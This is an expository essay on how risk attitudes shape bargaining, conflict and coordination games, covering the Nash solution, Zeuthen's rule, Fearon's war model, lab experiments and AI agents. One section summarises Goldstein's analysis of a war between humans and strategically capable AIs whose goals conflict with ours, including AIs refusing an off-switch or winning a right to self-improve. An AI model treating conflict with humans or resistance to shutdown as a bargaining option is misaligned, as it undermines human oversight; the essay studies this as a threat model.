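Volij and Winter challenge the theorem by asking why risk attitudes should affect a deal that contains no gamble. Roth answered that bargainers face a risk during the talks, since neither knows what the other will do and the talks may fail. Volij and Winter object that Nash's model doesn't include the probabilities of failure, so it's unclear why they should influence the result. Two models of the bargaining process address this objection by explicitly including the risk of breakdown.

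The first is older than Nash's work. In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed that the side less willing to risk a breakdown makes the next concession. When nothing is the alternative to a deal, an agent's risk limit is the highest chance of breakdown it would accept to get its own demand instead of the other side's offer:

risk limit = 1 − (utility of the other side's offer) / (utility of own demand)

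Suppose each agent demands $80 and offers the other $20. The neutral agent's limit is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75. The cautious agent's limit is lower, at 1 − √20/√80 = 0.5, so it concedes. Under Zeuthen's rule, it concedes just enough to make the neutral agent's limit the lower one, which in whole dollars means cutting its demand to $48. The neutral agent must then concede, but it only has to cut its demand to $79 before the cautious agent must concede again. If they continue this way, they agree on $67 for the neutral agent and $33 for the cautious one.

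The process ends at the Nash solution, to the nearest dollar, for a general reason that John Harsanyi pointed out in 1956. Agent A has the lower risk limit exactly when A's proposal gives a lower product of the two agents' utilities than B's does. The agent with the lower risk limit concedes, so the proposal with the lower product is always the one replaced, and the product rises until there is nothing left to concede.

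Zeuthen's rule describes how agents might concede, but it does not show that they would gain by following it. The second model accounts for their incentives. In the alternating-offers game that Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, one side proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-proposal. In 1986, Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky studied a version in which the talks may break down after each rejection.

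Suppose the chance of breakdown is 10%. In equilibrium each proposer offers just enough to make the other side indifferent between accepting and waiting to make its own proposal. Let a be what the cautious agent gets when the neutral agent proposes, and b what it gets when it makes the proposal itself. The two conditions are

√a = 0.9√b and 100 − b = 0.9(100 − a)

They give a = $29.89 and b = $36.90. When the neutral agent offers $29.89, the cautious agent could refuse and have a 90% chance of $36.90, which is worth $33.21 on average. It accepts, giving up $3.32 of expected gain to avoid the gamble. With a 1% chance of breakdown, the two amounts are $33.00 and $33.67, and as the chance shrinks towards zero both approach the $33.33 of the Nash solution. In equilibrium the first offer is accepted, so the talks never break down, but the possibility that they could still lowers the cautious agent's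 share.

In Rubinstein's original version, delay reduces the value of a deal but talks cannot break down. Volij and Winter note that the two versions are equivalent for agents that maximise expected utility. They differ for an agent whose caution lies in how it weights probabilities, such as the rank-dependent agent that has utility x and weights a chance p as p². The Nash solution gives this agent half the surplus against a neutral opponent, and so does the game of delay when both sides are equally and almost perfectly patient. In the game with a small chance of breakdown, refusing an offer is a gamble, so the agent behaves exactly like the √x agent and gets about a third.

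### The caution that matters

Fear of breakdown causes the loss, so an agent's general caution can be a poor guide to how well it will bargain. Rausser and Simon call the accepted link between risk aversion and weak bargaining "highly fragile". They show that an agent can be more cautious than another about nearly every gamble and still be the tougher bargainer against every opponent, provided it is less afraid of getting nothing or almost nothing.

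An agent might badly need its first $10, perhaps to pay a fee that keeps it running. Each of those dollars is worth nine times as much to it as any later dollar, and beyond $10 it is risk-neutral. An agent with utility √x is more cautious than this one about any gamble that is certain to pay at least $10. But when each bargains with a risk-neutral opponent over $100, the Nash solution gives the needy agent $10 and the √x agent $33.33. The needy agent gets less because it gains so much from its first $10 that it has little reason to risk losing the deal by holding out for more.

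A test of risk attitudes can therefore predict bargaining only if it includes a chance of getting nothing. Mikaelson and colleagues' large-stakes gambles don't include one, because they always pay at least half of the expected value. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly risk-neutral on those gambles but cautious about an even chance of $400 or nothing, and the second result is more relevant to a negotiation that might fail.

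Rausser and Simon also show that, to compare two agents against a given opponent under the Nash solution, we only need to know how they rank gambles whose outcomes range from a breakdown to the amount that the bolder one would get. A company that wants to know whether its agent will give away too much could therefore concentrate its tests on that range.

### What the bolder agent has to know

In Nash's model, each side knows the other's utility function. Zeuthen's rule and the alternating-offers game require similar knowledge, because an agent has to work out what the other side would accept. Without this knowledge, the bolder agent may not gain an advantage.

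Suppose that in the earlier game with a 10% chance of breakdown, the neutral agent proposes first and wrongly believes that its opponent is neutral too. Between two neutral agents, the proposer would keep $52.63 of the $100, so the neutral agent offers $47.37, and the cautious agent accepts. The cautious agent would have accepted $29.89, so the mistake costs the neutral agent $17.48.

The cautious agent's ignorance of its opponent's attitude to risk can also hurt both agents. If the cautious agent proposes first and believes that the neutral agent is as cautious as itself, it offers $44.75. The neutral agent rejects this because it expects to do better by making the next proposal, and the talks then have a 10% chance of collapsing. The cautious agent settles for the usual smaller share only if it recognises that its opponent is bolder, either at the start or before the talks break down.

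A cautious agent isn't always better off hiding its caution when attitudes to risk are private. In 1985, Martin Osborne studied a simple bargaining model that includes contests of waiting, in which each side is unsure about the other. He found that an increase in one side's risk aversion can leave its opponent worse off, and that an agent may want to appear more risk-averse than it is. The theorem's prediction therefore doesn't apply to every negotiation between strangers.

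An AI agent's attitude to risk may be harder to keep private than a person's. Anyone who knows which model runs the other side's agent can test that model on a price list of gambles before the talks begin. The test would reveal less if the principal had changed the agent's behaviour with a private prompt, further training or a pay scheme, but the other side may still be able to infer the agent's attitude from its offers during the talks.

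### Experiments with people

The theory is hard to test on people because experimenters can't observe their utility functions. One solution is to have people bargain over lottery tickets instead of money. Each person can win only one fixed prize, and an agreement divides 100 tickets that determine each person's chance of winning. Someone who maximises expected utility then values a deal in proportion to the number of tickets they get, whatever their attitude to risk, so the Nash solution gives each side 50 tickets. This holds even if one person's prize is $5 and the other's is $20.

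*Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports one of a series of experiments that varied how much each side knew about the other's prize. In the series, people who knew only their own prize tended to agree on equal chances of winning. When both knew both prizes, many moved towards equal expected winnings, which in the $5 and $20 example would mean 80 tickets for the person with the smaller prize. Differences in risk attitude can't explain the change, because the tickets had removed their influence. The bargainers seem to have been drawn to whatever division looked fair or obvious given what they knew, which economists call a focal point.

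Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1985), in *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, then tested the effect of risk aversion in three experiments. The theory predicted that the more risk-averse person would do worse in ordinary bargaining but not in games where an agreement could turn out worse than a breakdown. The results went in the predicted direction but supported the theory only modestly. For the sums involved, risk aversion appeared to have a smaller effect than focal points had in the earlier experiments.

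*The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* later separated risk attitudes from optimism. Dickinson first measured people's risk attitudes with ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, then had 63 pairs bargain for 15 rounds each. In each two-minute round, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a number that determined how they would divide $2. An even split was at 500, and each unit was worth half a cent. Dickinson hid this midpoint by showing each side only its own payoffs and suggesting a different range of numbers to each. In five rounds, both sides got nothing if they failed to agree. In the other ten, a random draw centred on 500 decided the split if they failed to agree, and Dickinson asked both sides beforehand what they expected from the draw.

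More risk-averse sellers took final positions about 20 units lower, worth 10 cents of the $2. They also did worse in the deals they reached. Dickinson found no significant effect for buyers on either measure. When he looked only at rounds that ended without agreement, the effect on final positions disappeared under one statistical method and appeared for buyers instead of sellers under another.

Optimism had a clearer effect than risk attitude. When the random draw had a wide spread, sellers expected it to give 537 on average and buyers expected 467, a gap worth 35 cents. Pairs with larger gaps were significantly more likely to fail to agree, while risk attitudes did not significantly affect the failure rate. The participants were on average slightly risk-averse and also too optimistic, so anyone who saw only their demands would have underestimated their caution.

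These weak results don't refute the theory, because it predicts only a small effect for buyers this mildly risk-averse. The average buyer's lottery choices fit the utility function x^0.77. Against a risk-neutral opponent, the Nash solution would give such a buyer 87 cents of the $2, only 13 cents less than half. If buyers counted their savings as part of their wealth, the predicted loss would be close to zero. Much larger stakes would test the theory better, since a CARA agent's disadvantage is small until the surplus is large relative to 1/α.

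The experiments do give reason not to use the theory to predict individual deals. In the rounds where both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, 18% of negotiations failed, although both models of the bargaining process predict an agreement every time. People also chose splits for reasons that the models leave out, such as fairness. Language models learn from human writing and may have picked up the same preference for even splits. If so, a cautious agent could do better against a bold one than the Nash solution predicts.

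## When the deal or its failure is itself a gamble

The theorem that caution weakens a bargainer assumes that a deal and a breakdown both give each side a sure amount. But a joint venture can lose money, and if failed talks lead to a lawsuit or a war, either side can win. A cautious agent dislikes whichever option contains the gamble, so it holds out for better terms when the deal is risky and concedes more when the breakdown is risky.

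### Risky deals

Roth and Rothblum showed that caution can improve an agent's terms when the deal itself is a gamble. Suppose two agents act for firms that want the same $100 contract, which only one can have. The agents can agree to draw lots for it, with the loser getting nothing, and they bargain over the odds. If they can't agree, each firm takes a smaller job that is sure to pay $25.

A risk-neutral agent will accept any chance of winning above 25%. The √x agent wants more than 50%, because it finds a half chance of $100 exactly as good as a sure $25. Between two neutral agents, the Nash solution gives each a 50% chance. If the √x agent replaces one of them and gets a chance p, the product of the two utility gains is

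(10p − 5) × (75 − 100p)

This is zero at p = 0.5 and p = 0.75 and largest halfway between them, so the cautious agent gets a 62.5% chance. Its opponent has to compensate it for giving up the sure $25.

The cautious agent still values its 62.5% chance at only $39, while a neutral agent would value a 50% chance at $50. But a risk-neutral company that employs the cautious agent gains, because it now receives $62.50 on average instead of $50. An agent so cautious that it insisted on more than a 75% chance would get no deal, because its neutral opponent won't accept less than 25%.

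Small changes to the example show when caution helps. A risk-neutral agent in the same position would get a 50% chance in every row.

| Loser of the draw gets | Each side gets without a deal | √x agent's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $25 | 62.5% |
| $25 | $25 | 50% |
| $25 | $0 | 16.7% |

The reversal occurs only in the first row, where the agent gets a sure amount if talks break down and might get less from a deal. If losing the draw is exactly as bad as having no deal, risk attitude makes no difference, so experimenters could use lottery tickets to remove its influence. If a breakdown is the worst outcome, the usual disadvantage applies.

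The two sides must also be unable to avoid the gamble. If the winning firm could pay the other a share of the $100, the Nash solution would be a guaranteed split that gives the cautious agent about $48.

An agent that bears the risk of a deal doesn't necessarily gain from being cautious. Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, had 48 students bargain in pairs over a sum that averaged €20. One side negotiated a fixed payment, and the other kept whatever remained after a random draw set the actual sum. In the riskiest version, the sum was either €12 or €28. If both sides have utility √x, the Nash solution sets the fixed payment at €10 when the sum is a certain €20 and at €8.40 in the riskiest version, so the side that bears the risk earns a premium of €1.60. But a risk-neutral agent in the same role would pay only €6.67. Both sides get nothing if they fail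 to agree, so no outcome of the deal is worse than a breakdown, and the more cautious agent still does worse.

The students' behaviour fitted both predictions. Fixed payments averaged less than half of the expected sum and fell as the risk rose, and the more risk-averse risk-bearers paid more. Risk also made agreement harder, which the theory doesn't predict. When the €20 was certain, 4% of pairs failed to agree, compared with nearly 20% in the riskiest version. Embrey and colleagues suggest that the two sides disagreed about what was fair, with the side receiving the fixed payment thinking of half the expected sum and the other side wanting compensation for its risk.

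### Conflict as a costly lottery

The standard model of risky breakdowns comes from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when both know that fighting will harm them and both could gain by settling beforehand. He treats war as a lottery in which each side has some chance of winning everything in dispute, but both are harmed whoever wins.

Suppose two agents dispute $100. Conflict would destroy $20 and give the remaining $80 to one side, with each equally likely to win it. The least an agent will accept in a settlement is its certainty equivalent for the conflict, which is $40 for a neutral agent, $20 for the risk-averse agent with utility √x, and $56.57 for a risk-seeking agent with utility x². They can settle peacefully if their two minimums add up to no more than $100.

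| Agent A | Agent B | What A can get in a peaceful settlement |
|---|---|---|
| √x | √x | $20 to $80 |
| √x | neutral | $20 to $60 |
| √x | x² | $20 to $43 |
| neutral | neutral | $40 to $60 |
| neutral | x² | $40 to $43 |
| x² | x² | none, since the two would need $113 |

Fearon proves that acceptable settlements always exist if neither side is risk-seeking, both agree on the odds, and they can divide what they are disputing in any proportion. If both sides are risk-averse, such settlements exist even when fighting costs nothing. For example, if two agents with √x utility had even odds of winning and the winner would keep the full $100, they could agree on any split that gave each of them between $25 and $75. Two risk-neutral agents would be indifferent between fighting and an even split.

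Replacing one of two neutral agents with the √x agent doubles the width of the range of acceptable settlements, from $20 to $40. But every settlement this adds gives the cautious agent less than $40. An opponent that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer needs to offer it only $20. With conflict as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the cautious agent $38.50 against a neutral opponent, where a neutral agent would get $50. Against the x² agent, the cautious agent gets about $31 if only sure divisions are possible. Its caution prevents the conflict that the x² agent would have with another agent as bold as itself, but also leaves the cautious agent with a smaller share.

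A risk-neutral company would rather fight than accept the $38.50 settlement its cautious agent signs, because a conflict would bring $40 on average. The company would do better still with a risk-neutral agent, which could get $50 without a fight.

### Risk-seeking agents

Fearon doubts that many leaders are risk-seeking. He compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler who keeps taking bets that can be expected to destroy the state, and names Hitler as a possible exception. Mild risk-seeking needn't lead to war, though. The lecture *Partial Information and the Puzzle of War* works through a version of Fearon's model in which two sides with utility x^1.5 can still settle but two with x² can't. In the $100 example, two equally risk-seeking agents can settle if their exponent is at most about 1.47. In the Rethink Priorities tests, the boldest answers came from Llama 4 Maverick when it played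 for its own tokens, and they fit an exponent of only about 1.07.

Even two x² agents have an alternative to fighting. They can toss a coin for the whole $100, which is the Nash solution for any two risk-seekers. Each prefers the toss to a conflict, where the winner would get only $80. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still fight for an even chance of $80, so the toss replaces the conflict only if something makes the loser accept the result.

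People may also be willing to gamble because they are behind. In *Prospect theory, fairness, and the escalation of conflict at negotiation impasse*, Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019) let the disadvantaged side escalate when talks reached a deadlock. Escalation was costly for both sides, and a random draw then decided the winner. People escalated more often when the possible outcomes were riskier, which is the opposite of what a risk-averse agent would do. The researchers had predicted this because they assumed that the pain of being behind grows more slowly as the gap widens, which makes a gamble to close the gap attractive. This pattern wouldn't show up in a price list of gambles, which includes no rival who is ahead.

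### Causes of conflict that caution does not remove

Fearon gives two main explanations for why two sides can fail to reach a settlement, even if acceptable ones nearly always exist. Each side may know things the other doesn't and have reasons to misrepresent them, or the sides may be unable to commit to a deal. Risk aversion can make the first problem less dangerous, but it doesn't remove either.

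If each side overestimates its own chance of winning, their minimum demands can add up to more than $100. Two neutral agents can still settle if neither puts its chance above 62.5%. For two √x agents, the limit is about 79% each. But an agent that is certain it will win believes it faces no gamble, so its minimum demand is $80 however risk-averse it is.

Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about its own army and about Russian weaknesses, but announcing that its forces were good would not have convinced the Russians.

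An agent may not know how cautious its opponent is. Suppose a risk-neutral agent makes a single offer to a stranger that is either risk-neutral or a cautious √x agent. Both types would accept $40, which would leave the proposer with $60. Only the cautious type would accept $20, so that offer leaves the proposer with $80 if the stranger is cautious but leads to a conflict worth $40 to the proposer if the stranger is risk-neutral. The lower offer is better on average if the stranger is more likely than not to be cautious.

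If most agents are cautious, a neutral proposer has a reason to make low offers to everyone, and it ends up fighting the neutral agents among them. A √x proposer would take the same risk only if it thought the stranger was more than 73% likely to be cautious. A cautious proposer therefore makes this kind of conflict less likely, although widespread caution among recipients can cause it.

The proposer can't solve the problem by asking, because a cautious agent would get a better offer by claiming to be risk-neutral. In Fearon's model, such costless statements change neither the demand nor the risk of war. Costly signals, such as mobilising troops, can reveal a side's determination because a less determined side might not want to send them. But they can also increase the risk of war.

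A side may choose to fight because its rival cannot commit to keeping a deal. Suppose the disputed $100 is the value of a data centre that will start earning money next year. Today each side has an even chance of winning a fight. By next year, side A's chance will be 90%, and nothing can stop A from reopening any deal they make now. If A can then dictate terms, it will leave a neutral side B with $8, the value of a 10% chance of $80. B is better off fighting today, when conflict is worth $40 to it.

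Making B cautious doesn't prevent the war. Fighting today is then worth only $20 to B, but that is still more than the 80 cents A will have to leave it next year. A cautious B would settle today for a promise of $20, but it has no reason to believe A would keep it. Fearon explains that in wars of this kind, the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect the other side to attack.

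### Applications to AI systems

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to future AIs that have roughly human-level power, reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. He argues that both of Fearon's problems would be unusually severe. AI systems' test scores don't translate into chances of winning a war, and neither side could estimate the odds from earlier wars between humans and AIs, because there have been none. Many people may also assume that AIs will always be docile, and so treat a human victory as certain.

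Commitment would be difficult because AI capabilities may keep growing, sometimes in sudden jumps. Some compromises that might prevent a war would also shift the balance of power, for example by weakening an AI that accepted an off-switch or strengthening one that won the right to improve itself. Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit, because AIs may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for the safety of their own.

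Goldstein doesn't discuss risk attitudes, but he in effect assumes that both sides are risk-neutral, because he values war at each side's expected share of what survives. One of his examples has a 50% chance of victory and a loss of 20% of the resources, the same numbers as in the $100 dispute.

An AI's risk aversion could make up for a great deal of human overconfidence, at the AI's expense. If humans wrongly counted on certain victory, they would demand $80 of the $100. A neutral AI that saw even odds would fight, while a √x AI would be just willing to take the remaining $20. Risk aversion would help much less with growing AI power, because humans would be the declining side and might attack early however cautious the AI was, since they couldn't rely on the terms it would offer later. Goldstein's proposals to measure AI capabilities better and to cap their growth address these problems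 directly, and would still be useful if AIs were risk-averse.

Bargaining between different developers' AI systems could also break down. Some researchers regard this as a catastrophic risk in its own right and argue that aligning each system would not be enough to prevent it. They see two ways for developers to address it in advance, either by building separate but compatible systems or by building a single joint system.

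The $100 example suggests that compatibility should include risk attitudes. Two x² systems could each faithfully serve a risk-seeking developer and still have no sure division that both would accept. Making one risk-neutral would allow a settlement, but only within a range of about $3. Making it as cautious as the √x agent would widen the range to about $23, almost entirely by lowering the minimum that system would accept. Each developer would therefore prefer the other's system to be the cautious one.

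## Dare or yield, and cooperate or play safe: how the game changes the effect

When agents bargain, they exchange offers before acting. Often they have to act without that exchange, as when two companies' software agents try to book the same block of computing time at the same moment. Each has to guess what the other will do and decide how sure it needs to be before acting on that guess. A cautious agent wants to be surer, and whether that helps or hurts depends on the game.

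### Chicken

Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the booking case, an agent can dare by claiming the whole block or yield by claiming only part of it. If both dare, the system rejects both bookings. The table shows what an agent gets in each case.

| | The other yields | The other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | $50 | $20 |
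| Dare | $80 | $0 |

Suppose an agent thinks the other will dare with probability p. Yielding then has an expected utility of (1 − p) × u(50) + p × u(20), and daring has (1 − p) × u(80), if the utility of nothing is zero. The two are equal when

p / (1 − p) = (u(80) − u(50)) / u(20)

The top of the fraction on the right is what an agent gains by daring against one that yields, and the bottom is what it loses by daring against one that dares. For a risk-neutral agent the fraction is 30/20, so it yields when p exceeds 0.60. The √x agent yields when p exceeds 0.30, and the x² agent only when p exceeds 0.91.

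Greater risk aversion lowers this threshold, whatever the utility functions. Pease and Whitmeyer (2023), in *Playing It Safe*, call one action safer than another if every increase in risk aversion widens the range of beliefs at which an agent prefers it. They prove that when each action is better against one of the other agent's two moves, as here, the safer action is the one whose payoffs lie between the other action's payoffs. Yielding pays $20 or $50 and daring pays $0 or $80, so yielding is safer.

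Whether an agent yields depends on the stakes as well as its attitude to risk. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), a study of learning agents, uses a version of the dare-or-yield game in which an agent loses 1 if it yields to a daring opponent and 10 in a collision. In that game, even a risk-neutral agent yields once the chance that the other dares exceeds 10%.

### Why the bolder agent gets to dare

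Chicken has two equilibria in which neither agent randomises. In each, one agent dares and the other yields. Both agents prefer either equilibrium to a collision, but each prefers the one in which it dares.

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to choose between equilibria, called risk dominance. If nothing is known about the beliefs of a neutral agent and a √x agent, each one's estimate of p, the chance that its opponent dares, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The neutral agent dares when its estimate is below 0.60, so it has a 60% chance of daring. The √x agent's threshold is 0.30, so it has a 30% chance. Each agent then responds to the other's chance of daring. The √x agent yields because 60% is above its threshold, and the neutral agent dares because 30% is below its own.

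A shortcut that gives the same answer is to multiply, for each equilibrium, the utility that each agent would lose by switching its action alone. The equilibrium with the higher product is risk-dominant. The product is 30 × 4.47 = 134 when the neutral agent dares and 20 × 1.87 = 37 when the √x agent dares. Rescaling either utility function multiplies both products by the same number, so it doesn't change the result.

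The agent with the higher threshold always dares under this criterion, even if the difference is tiny. A small difference in caution therefore matters more in Chicken than in bargaining, where it only slightly reduces the more cautious agent's share of the surplus. Claude Opus 5's answers about lotteries for a human user fit a threshold of about 0.46 or 0.54, depending on which utility function describes them. If those answers carried over to games, Claude Opus 5 would get $20 in Chicken and a risk-neutral opponent would get $80. In bargaining over $200, the same answers implied a share of $86 to $90.

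If the two agents are identical, the risk-dominance criterion can't favour either of them. *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) applies it to symmetric Chicken and arrives at a third equilibrium, in which both agents randomise.

### The paradox of the mixed equilibrium

An agent will randomise between daring and yielding only if it finds them equally good, which happens when the other agent dares with the first agent's threshold probability. So in the mixed equilibrium, each agent's behaviour depends on the other's attitude to risk. The neutral agent dares with probability 0.30, which is the √x agent's threshold. The √x agent is more cautious but dares twice as often, because the neutral agent's threshold is 0.60.

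The √x agent also earns more, averaging $50 to the neutral agent's $32. The neutral agent would average the same $32 against another neutral agent. The chance of a collision is 18%, compared with 36% between two neutral agents.

Engelmann and Steiner (2006) prove in *The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games* that this holds for any game with Chicken's order of payoffs. When an agent becomes more risk-averse, its riskier action becomes less attractive to it, so the other agent has to make that action's good outcome more likely to restore the first agent's indifference. In Chicken, the good outcome of daring is that the other agent yields. The other agent therefore has to yield more often, which always benefits the first agent.

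The effect also occurs in games other than Chicken. Engelmann and Steiner estimate that a little risk aversion raises an agent's average payoff in more than three quarters of two-by-two games with a mixed equilibrium and randomly drawn payoffs.

The table compares what three agents would get on average against a risk-neutral opponent.

| Agent | If the bolder agent dares | In the mixed equilibrium |
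|---|---|---|
| √x | $20 | $50 |
| neutral | no bolder agent | $32 |
| x² | $80 | $14 |

Boldness helps greatly in the first column of results but hurts just as clearly in the second. A prediction about Chicken is therefore not very useful unless it specifies how the agents reach an equilibrium.

### Which equilibrium the agents reach

Two agents that meet repeatedly can learn what to expect from each other. In fictitious play, each agent estimates the probability that the other will dare from how often it has dared before, then picks the best reply. Suppose a neutral agent and a √x agent both start by believing that the other dares 10% of the time, and count that guess as ten past rounds. Both dare and collide. After three collisions, each agent's estimate is 4 in 13, or 31%, and the √x agent begins to yield. The neutral agent, which yields only if its estimate is above 60%, keeps daring.

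When the two agents start with the same expectations, the bolder one ends up daring. If both had started with an estimate of 90%, both would have yielded at first. After six rounds the neutral agent's estimate would have fallen to 56% and it would have started to dare, while the √x agent would have kept yielding.

Different expectations can reverse the roles. If the √x agent starts out expecting a 10% chance that the other will dare, and the neutral agent expects a 90% chance, the √x agent dares in the first round, the neutral agent yields, and every later round confirms their expectations. A cautious agent with a reputation for daring can therefore do well. *Learning, tracing, and risk dominance*, by Hendon, Jacobsen and colleagues, studies a general version of this learning process in two-by-two games and finds that it always converges. As agents put more weight on their initial beliefs,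 the process leads from those beliefs to almost the same equilibrium as the procedure behind risk dominance does.

The mixed equilibrium is more plausible among strangers. In a large population of neutral agents that meet at random and can't tell each other apart, daring does better than yielding when fewer than 60% dare and worse when more do, so the population settles at 60%. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) notes that only the mixed equilibrium is evolutionarily stable in this sense. It also reports that people cooperate about half the time in single rounds of Chicken, but this doesn't show that individuals randomize, because pairs in which one always dares and the other always yields would produce the same figure.

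The paradoxical case, in which a cautious agent faces a neutral one, is much less stable. If the neutral agent dares slightly more than 30% of the time, the √x agent does best to yield every time, and the neutral agent then does best to dare every time. The case also requires the neutral agent to know that its opponent is cautious. If it mistakes the √x agent for another neutral agent and dares 60% of the time, the √x agent yields and averages $32. When two agents that differ in boldness meet repeatedly, the equilibrium in which the bolder one dares is the better prediction, so a company might prefer to send a daring agent.

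Engelmann and Steiner's result matters more in games that have only a mixed equilibrium, such as one between an auditor who chooses which accounts to check and a cheat who chooses which to falsify. They cite simulations by Huck, Müller and Strobel in which risk-averse agents had an advantage across random two-by-two games. The size of the advantage depended on the rule for choosing between equilibria, and it was particularly large in games with only a mixed equilibrium.

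### The Stag Hunt

In Chicken, a cautious agent loses but its opponent gains, whereas in the Stag Hunt its caution can leave both worse off. The name comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) defines the game as a choice between a safe action, whose payoff doesn't depend on anyone else, and a risky action, whose payoff rises as more players choose it.

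Suppose two agents can build a joint product. Each gets $80 if both work on it, and an agent that works on it alone gets nothing. Either can instead do a separate job for a sure $40. The game has two equilibria, one where both work on the product and one where both do separate jobs.

An agent should cooperate if it thinks the probability that the other will cooperate is above u(40)/u(80). This threshold is 0.71 for the √x agent, 0.50 for the neutral agent and 0.25 for the x² agent. The √x agent would turn down the joint product even if it thought its partner was 70% likely to cooperate, though cooperating would then be worth $56 on average, compared with $40 for playing safe.

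Risk dominance works as before. If we know nothing about an agent's beliefs, the chance that it cooperates is 29% for the √x agent, 50% for the neutral agent and 75% for the x² agent. Each agent then compares its partner's chance of cooperating with the confidence it needs to cooperate itself. Cooperation is risk-dominant when the two agents' required confidence levels add up to less than 1.

| Pair | Sum of the confidence levels | Each agent gets |
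|---|---|---|
| √x and √x | 1.41 | $40 |
| √x and neutral | 1.21 | $40 |
| neutral and neutral | 1.00 | tie between $40 and $80 |
| √x and x² | 0.96 | $80 |
| neutral and x² | 0.75 | $80 |

With a neutral partner, the √x agent's caution leaves each side $40 worse off than if both had cooperated. With the bolder x² agent, it can expect cooperation with probability 0.75, which is just enough to make it cooperate too. The √x agent therefore gains from its partner's boldness without any change in its own attitude to risk, whereas in Chicken it would lose from that boldness.

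Pease and Whitmeyer give an example in which changing only the agents' attitude to risk changes which choice is risk-dominant, meaning better against a partner equally likely to choose either. Two agents get 16 each if both choose A and 8 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one that chose A gets nothing and the other gets 7. For risk-neutral agents, A is worth 8 on average and B is worth 7.5, so A is risk-dominant. For risk-averse agents with utility √x, A is worth 2 on average and B about 2.74, so B is risk-dominant, even though each agent gets half as much when both choose B as when both choose A.

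There is another reason to take risk dominance seriously. As Pease and Whitmeyer recount, Carlsson and van Damme showed in 1993 that when rational players in a two-by-two game each see the payoffs with a small private error, they end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the error shrinks. But people don't reliably choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?* reports an experiment in which only half of the subjects chose the action for an equilibrium that was both risk-dominant and better for everyone.

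### Caution about other agents

The agents discussed so far treat uncertainty about each other as they would a coin toss. Researchers who train agents together have found it useful to distinguish strategic risk aversion, which is caution about what other agents will do, from caution about chance events in the environment. A price list of lotteries can't measure strategic risk aversion because the lotteries involve no other agents.

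Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, define it with an imaginary adversary. An agent expects its partner to follow some strategy x, which gives a probability to each of the partner's actions. The adversary may replace x with a worse strategy p, but pays a penalty that grows with the difference between them. With a common choice of penalty, the agent values its own strategy at

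the minimum over p of: average payoff if the partner plays p + (1/τ) × KL(p, x)

KL(p, x) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities p are from the probabilities x. It is the sum of p(a) × log(p(a)/x(a)) over the partner's actions a, and is zero when p and x are the same. τ sets how cautious the agent is. When τ is close to zero, the penalty for any change is so large that the adversary keeps x as it is, and the agent is risk-neutral. When τ is very large, the agent plans for the worst its partner could do.

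For any single action, this value equals the certainty equivalent of a CARA agent with α = τ. In the Stag Hunt with τ = 0.01 per dollar and a partner that is 60% likely to cooperate, the adversary cuts that chance to 40%. This lowers the average payoff of cooperating from $48 to $32, and the adversary's penalty adds back $8. The agent therefore values cooperation at about $40, the same as the safe job.

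Unlike an agent with ordinary CARA preferences, a strategically risk-averse agent dislikes only the uncertainty its partner creates, and averages over its own random choices in the usual way. Mazumdar and colleagues need this restriction because the game might have no equilibrium if agents also disliked their own randomness.

Mazumdar and colleagues also assume that agents make mistakes. Each agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones but never rules any out, and a second number, ε, sets how noisy its choices are. The result is called a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. Computing an ordinary equilibrium can be intractable even with two players, but learning algorithms can find this one efficiently in every finite game, as long as the players' caution and noise satisfy a condition that doesn't depend on the payoffs. With values that meet this condition, the model could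 reproduce the average choices people made in 13 laboratory games to within 1%. Each game needed suitable values of τ and ε, so the close fit shows that the model is flexible enough to describe people's choices, but not that it can predict them.

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives another reason to train agents this way. An agent that dislikes variable outcomes is less sensitive to errors in its model of the game, to noise in limited data and to wrong assumptions about its opponents.

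### Training agents to work with strangers

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. Agents that learn together often adapt so closely to one another that they fail with other partners. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this failure to free-riding, where one agent learns to leave the work to its partner. When two agents that have both learned to do this are paired, neither does the work.

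Their games give every agent the same shared reward minus a private cost for its own effort. In the simplest one, both agents receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. A worker therefore gets 0.6 whatever its partner does, while a free-rider gets 1 if its partner works and 0 otherwise. This is close to Chicken, with free-riding as the daring action and working as the yielding one.

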